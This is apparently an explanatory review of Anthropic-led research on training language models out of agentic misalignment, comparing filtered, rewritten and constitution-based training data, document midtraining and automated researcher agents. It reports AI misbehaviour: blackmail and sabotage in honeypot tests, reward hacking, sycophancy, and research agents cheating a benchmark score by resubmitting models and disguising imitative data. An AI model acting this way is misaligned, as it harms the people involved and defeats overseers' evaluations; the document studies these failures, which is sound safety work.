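Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model, like Claude itself, was poorly calibrated about how to behave in such scenarios. That is plausible if the preference model was trained mainly on comparisons of chat responses, which would have taught it little about how an agent with access to a company's email should behave.

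The result is weaker evidence about human preference, because nobody read these transcripts and chose the ones they liked. The preference model's score is a proxy for human choice, and it can fail in unfamiliar situations even if people would choose well. Most people would presumably reject a transcript in which an assistant blackmails someone. The preference model also may not have been trained on human choices alone, since the one for Claude 2 was also trained on AI judgements of harmlessness.

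The judge's job was also easier because it had to detect the behaviour that the evaluation measures, while the preference model had to rate the whole response with a single number. The comparison therefore supports using a precise criterion rather than a general score for this task, but it does not show how well a judge with a vaguer instruction would have done.

### Better responses for the same judge

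The researchers then changed the responses by adding an instruction about values to the system prompt while Claude was responding, and removed the instruction before training. They tried separate instructions on honesty, transparency, social norms, uncertainty, unjust rules and deference to people. The best was a combination that told Claude to admit uncertainty, reject deception and object openly to unjust rules, but leave the final decision to people.

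Anthropic again kept only transcripts in which Claude did not take the unethical option. Fine-tuning on responses produced with the best instruction reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, attributes the 3% to "rewriting the responses", but the full report describes sampling new responses and filtering them.

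Two transcripts that would both pass the judge illustrate the difference. Without an added instruction, the boat assistant refuses to sabotage its rival but spends most of its answer on the rival's poor safety record. With the instruction, an assistant in a different scenario lists its obligations, notes that changing performance data would be falsification, and decides to raise its objection through proper channels.

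Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in an example matter more than the action. The reasons are the explanation Claude gives in its response, since they had turned off its separate internal reasoning. The conclusion is plausible, but the instruction may also have changed the length or tone of the responses. Training on the same transcripts with the explanations removed would be a more direct test.

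Removing a prompt after sampling had the opposite effect on GPT-4o-mini. The model learned to cheat from honest answers because they had been sampled with a prompt that encouraged cheating. Anthropic lowered the misalignment rate further by putting a harmful instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses during training.

### The difficult-advice dataset

Training on close copies of a test can improve a model's result on that test without improving its behaviour more generally. The researchers therefore built a dataset in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asks Claude for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, suggests different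 levels of approval for different risks, and asks whether the approval process could be made faster.

The pipeline has six steps:

1. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should think and behave, is the starting point. The researchers divide it into sections that different prompts can address.
2. The pipeline generates scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
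3. Claude drafts the user's prompt.
4. Claude reviews the draft and improves it, for example by removing background that a real user would leave out.
5. Claude answers under an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude rereads the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

Only 3 million tokens of this data matched the best result from the honeypot scenarios, which had taken about 28 times as much.

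| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | | 22% |
| Honeypot scenarios, filtered by preference model | | Above 15% |
| Honeypot scenarios, filtered by judge | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypot scenarios, added instruction and judge | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice without the final rewrite | | 19% |

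Leaving out the fourth step made no clear difference, with a rate of 2%. Leaving out the sixth step raised the rate to 19%, close to Claude's starting rate. This is surprising, because Claude had written the answers in the fifth step under an instruction about the constitution, and a similar technique had worked well on the honeypot scenarios. Perhaps when examples are so unlike the test, a model can apply their principles elsewhere only if those principles are stated very clearly.

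The rewriting did not depend on a stronger model, since Claude Sonnet 4 both produced the data and was trained on it. But revising an answer may improve it even without the constitution. Having Claude revise the answers without seeing the constitution would show how much the constitution contributed. The dataset was also less independent of the evaluation than its subject suggests, because the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them when the pipeline generated its list of principles. That behaviour was a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests.

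### Why rewriting is not selection

Rewriting can add a response that the pool lacks, such as one that explains its principles well, while a selector can only choose among existing responses. Rewriting also keeps prompts that a filter would lose by rejecting every response to them.

The constitution could be used to filter drafts, keeping those that already came close to it, but Anthropic used it to rewrite them. The improvement from 19% to 1% is therefore evidence for rewriting to a written standard. It does not show that filtering by the same standard would beat filtering by preference.

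The judge and the preference model can be compared only on the original honeypot responses, where both chose from what Claude had written without help. The fall from 15% to 3% came from changing the responses while keeping the scenarios and the judge's criterion, so better responses made more difference than the judge's check alone. The check was also a very limited use of criteria, since it covered one action and ignored the reasoning. A judge that graded the reasoning might have found some good explanations in the original pool. A fairer test of the two selectors would mix rewritten and unrewritten answers in one pool and compare which ones each kept.

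*GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, compared excluding unsafe answers with revising them. The researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks such as mathematics, with safety examples making up a tenth of the data to stop the models from becoming less safe. The models had written these examples themselves, and a separate model flagged the unsafe answers. Llama 3 gave harmful responses to 4.99% of test prompts when the researchers excluded the flagged answers, and to 0.58% when they revised them into safe ones instead. For OLMo 2, which was already much safer, the rates were 0.55% and 0.50%.

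The Llama result supports rewriting, but some of the gain may have come from training on difficult requests. Revision also kept the hardest prompts. These usually made up less than a tenth of the synthetic data, but Fang and colleagues sampled them more heavily, aiming to make them half of the safety examples. The researchers measured harmful answers and task accuracy, but not whether the model began refusing harmless requests.

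Editing can also fail if it removes only the visible misconduct. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) found that deleting harmful actions from agent transcripts barely changed how often the trained model leaked confidential information (24.6% with the deletions, 24.9% without). Training on transcripts that were harmless from the start led to a rate of 15.5%.

Rewriting and selection can work together. When Anthropic generates documents about the constitution, Claude rewrites each one and a scoring step then removes those that still do not fit. Because the rewriting comes first, the scoring step selects from a better pool.

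### Wider audits and the limits of the evidence

Anthropic also tested the models with an automated audit covering a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on honeypot scenarios reduced misalignment on the honeypots but not on this audit. The difficult-advice model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on the small and large honeypot sets. This makes it less likely that the difficult-advice dataset merely taught Claude to pass three tests.

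Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the honeypot scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only supporting evidence for the experiments' findings. It does show why developers should be wary of training on close copies of an evaluation, which makes the evaluation much less useful for warning of misbehavior.

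According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment evaluation, but that result covers only the tested scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, in leading models from several developers.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations may miss dangerous situations, and that they have no systematic evidence about how the methods will work as models grow. They do not fully understand why some of the methods work. They also do not claim that this training would stop a model from learning to reward hack in reinforcement learning that encourages it.

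Anthropic trained and tested its own models, using its own scenarios and audit, and has an interest in showing that its safety training works. Other developers may get different results with different base models. Outside researchers can more easily test the other main part of Anthropic's approach, teaching principles through documents, because they can try it on open models.

### Teaching the principles before the examples

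Kutasov and colleagues first trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which contain no example responses in the usual chat format. They then gave the model a small amount of ordinary chat training. A large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These rates are for blackmail alone, so they are not comparable with Claude Sonnet 4's 22%, which is an average over three honeypots. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

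*Model Spec Midtraining*, also from May 2026, applies the idea to a model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave. According to the summary on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teaching a model the content of its spec "shapes and improves" how it generalises from later training. Teaching the spec first matters because an example can fit several principles, and a model that has already been taught which principle applies may generalise from it differently.

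*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an invented shipping business. An AI dispatcher can assign each trading run either to the cheapest crew or to the crew that a charter favours. The charter never mentions cost and favours the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year. One copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then learned from the same kind of examples, 8,192 cases in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter favoured.

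When the researchers tested the models on cases where the two principles disagreed, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The models had learned conflicting rules from examples that were all correct under both principles, so filtering out incorrect choices could not have prevented this.

The effect was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew, the model that had learned the charter followed it only 13% of the time. Its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the charter and agreement with it about as much as before, so a developer who only asked about its principles would not have noticed the change. A filter can easily let through that many bad examples, as the invented filter in the earlier worked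 example did.

Documents were also an unreliable substitute for examples. When the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, training on the charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. These results come mostly from single training runs on a simple task. Baines and colleagues used public methods, and they expect leading developers to have better ones.

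Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a case in which training on documents made the outcome worse. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. They wanted to prevent a known side effect, in which a model that learns to reward hack also starts to misbehave more generally. The model endorsed the idea, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning on coding tasks with faulty tests, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Telling the model in a prompt during training that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the side effect. Jose and Stastny suggest that training on documents can create a new association but does not easily replace an old one, in this case between cheating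 and being a bad actor.

### AI agents that propose the training data

Developers may want to automate the work of iterating on documents, prompts and rewrites. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) gave this work to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and its data, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. It could then build on its own results and those of the other agents.

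This is also selection by explicit criteria, but it chooses whole training recipes instead of single examples. The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a recipe achieves,

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. This mean is zero if any benchmark score fails to improve, so a recipe could not score well by improving on only one test of sycophancy.

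Sycophancy was the hardest of the ten failures to fix. The best recipe closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking. For a model that started at 0.50 on every sycophancy benchmark, closing 26% of the gap would mean reaching 0.63. For every failure, the best recipe also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

Of the recipes for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents produced cleaner examples by steering the model's internal activity away from sycophancy while it wrote. As in the experiments on Claude, the agents improved the pool of examples instead of relying on a filter. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model's answers, so any improvement had to come from their method.

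The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 human safety researchers on all seven failures for which they submitted ideas. Each researcher had up to eight hours but could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 recipes per failure. Chen and colleagues point out that the best of so many noisy scores is biased upwards, and they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

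Anthropic's check for lost abilities was weak. It ruled out a recipe only if the trained model was clearly worse on knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, and the tests had so few questions that they could miss a drop of about 11 points. Scores on IFEval, the test of following instructions, fell for all ten winning recipes, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A developer might not accept a loss that large in exchange for less sycophancy.

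A monitor also found agents cheating on the scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents disguised training data that imitated a benchmark. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the monitor could have missed better-hidden cheating.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 proposed only training data, for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some supervised training on alignment but had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The best dataset had about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data. Training on it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

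In its summary, Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. But the usual procedure has to cover much more than ten failures. The agent also chose its dataset using the same audit that supplied the final score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
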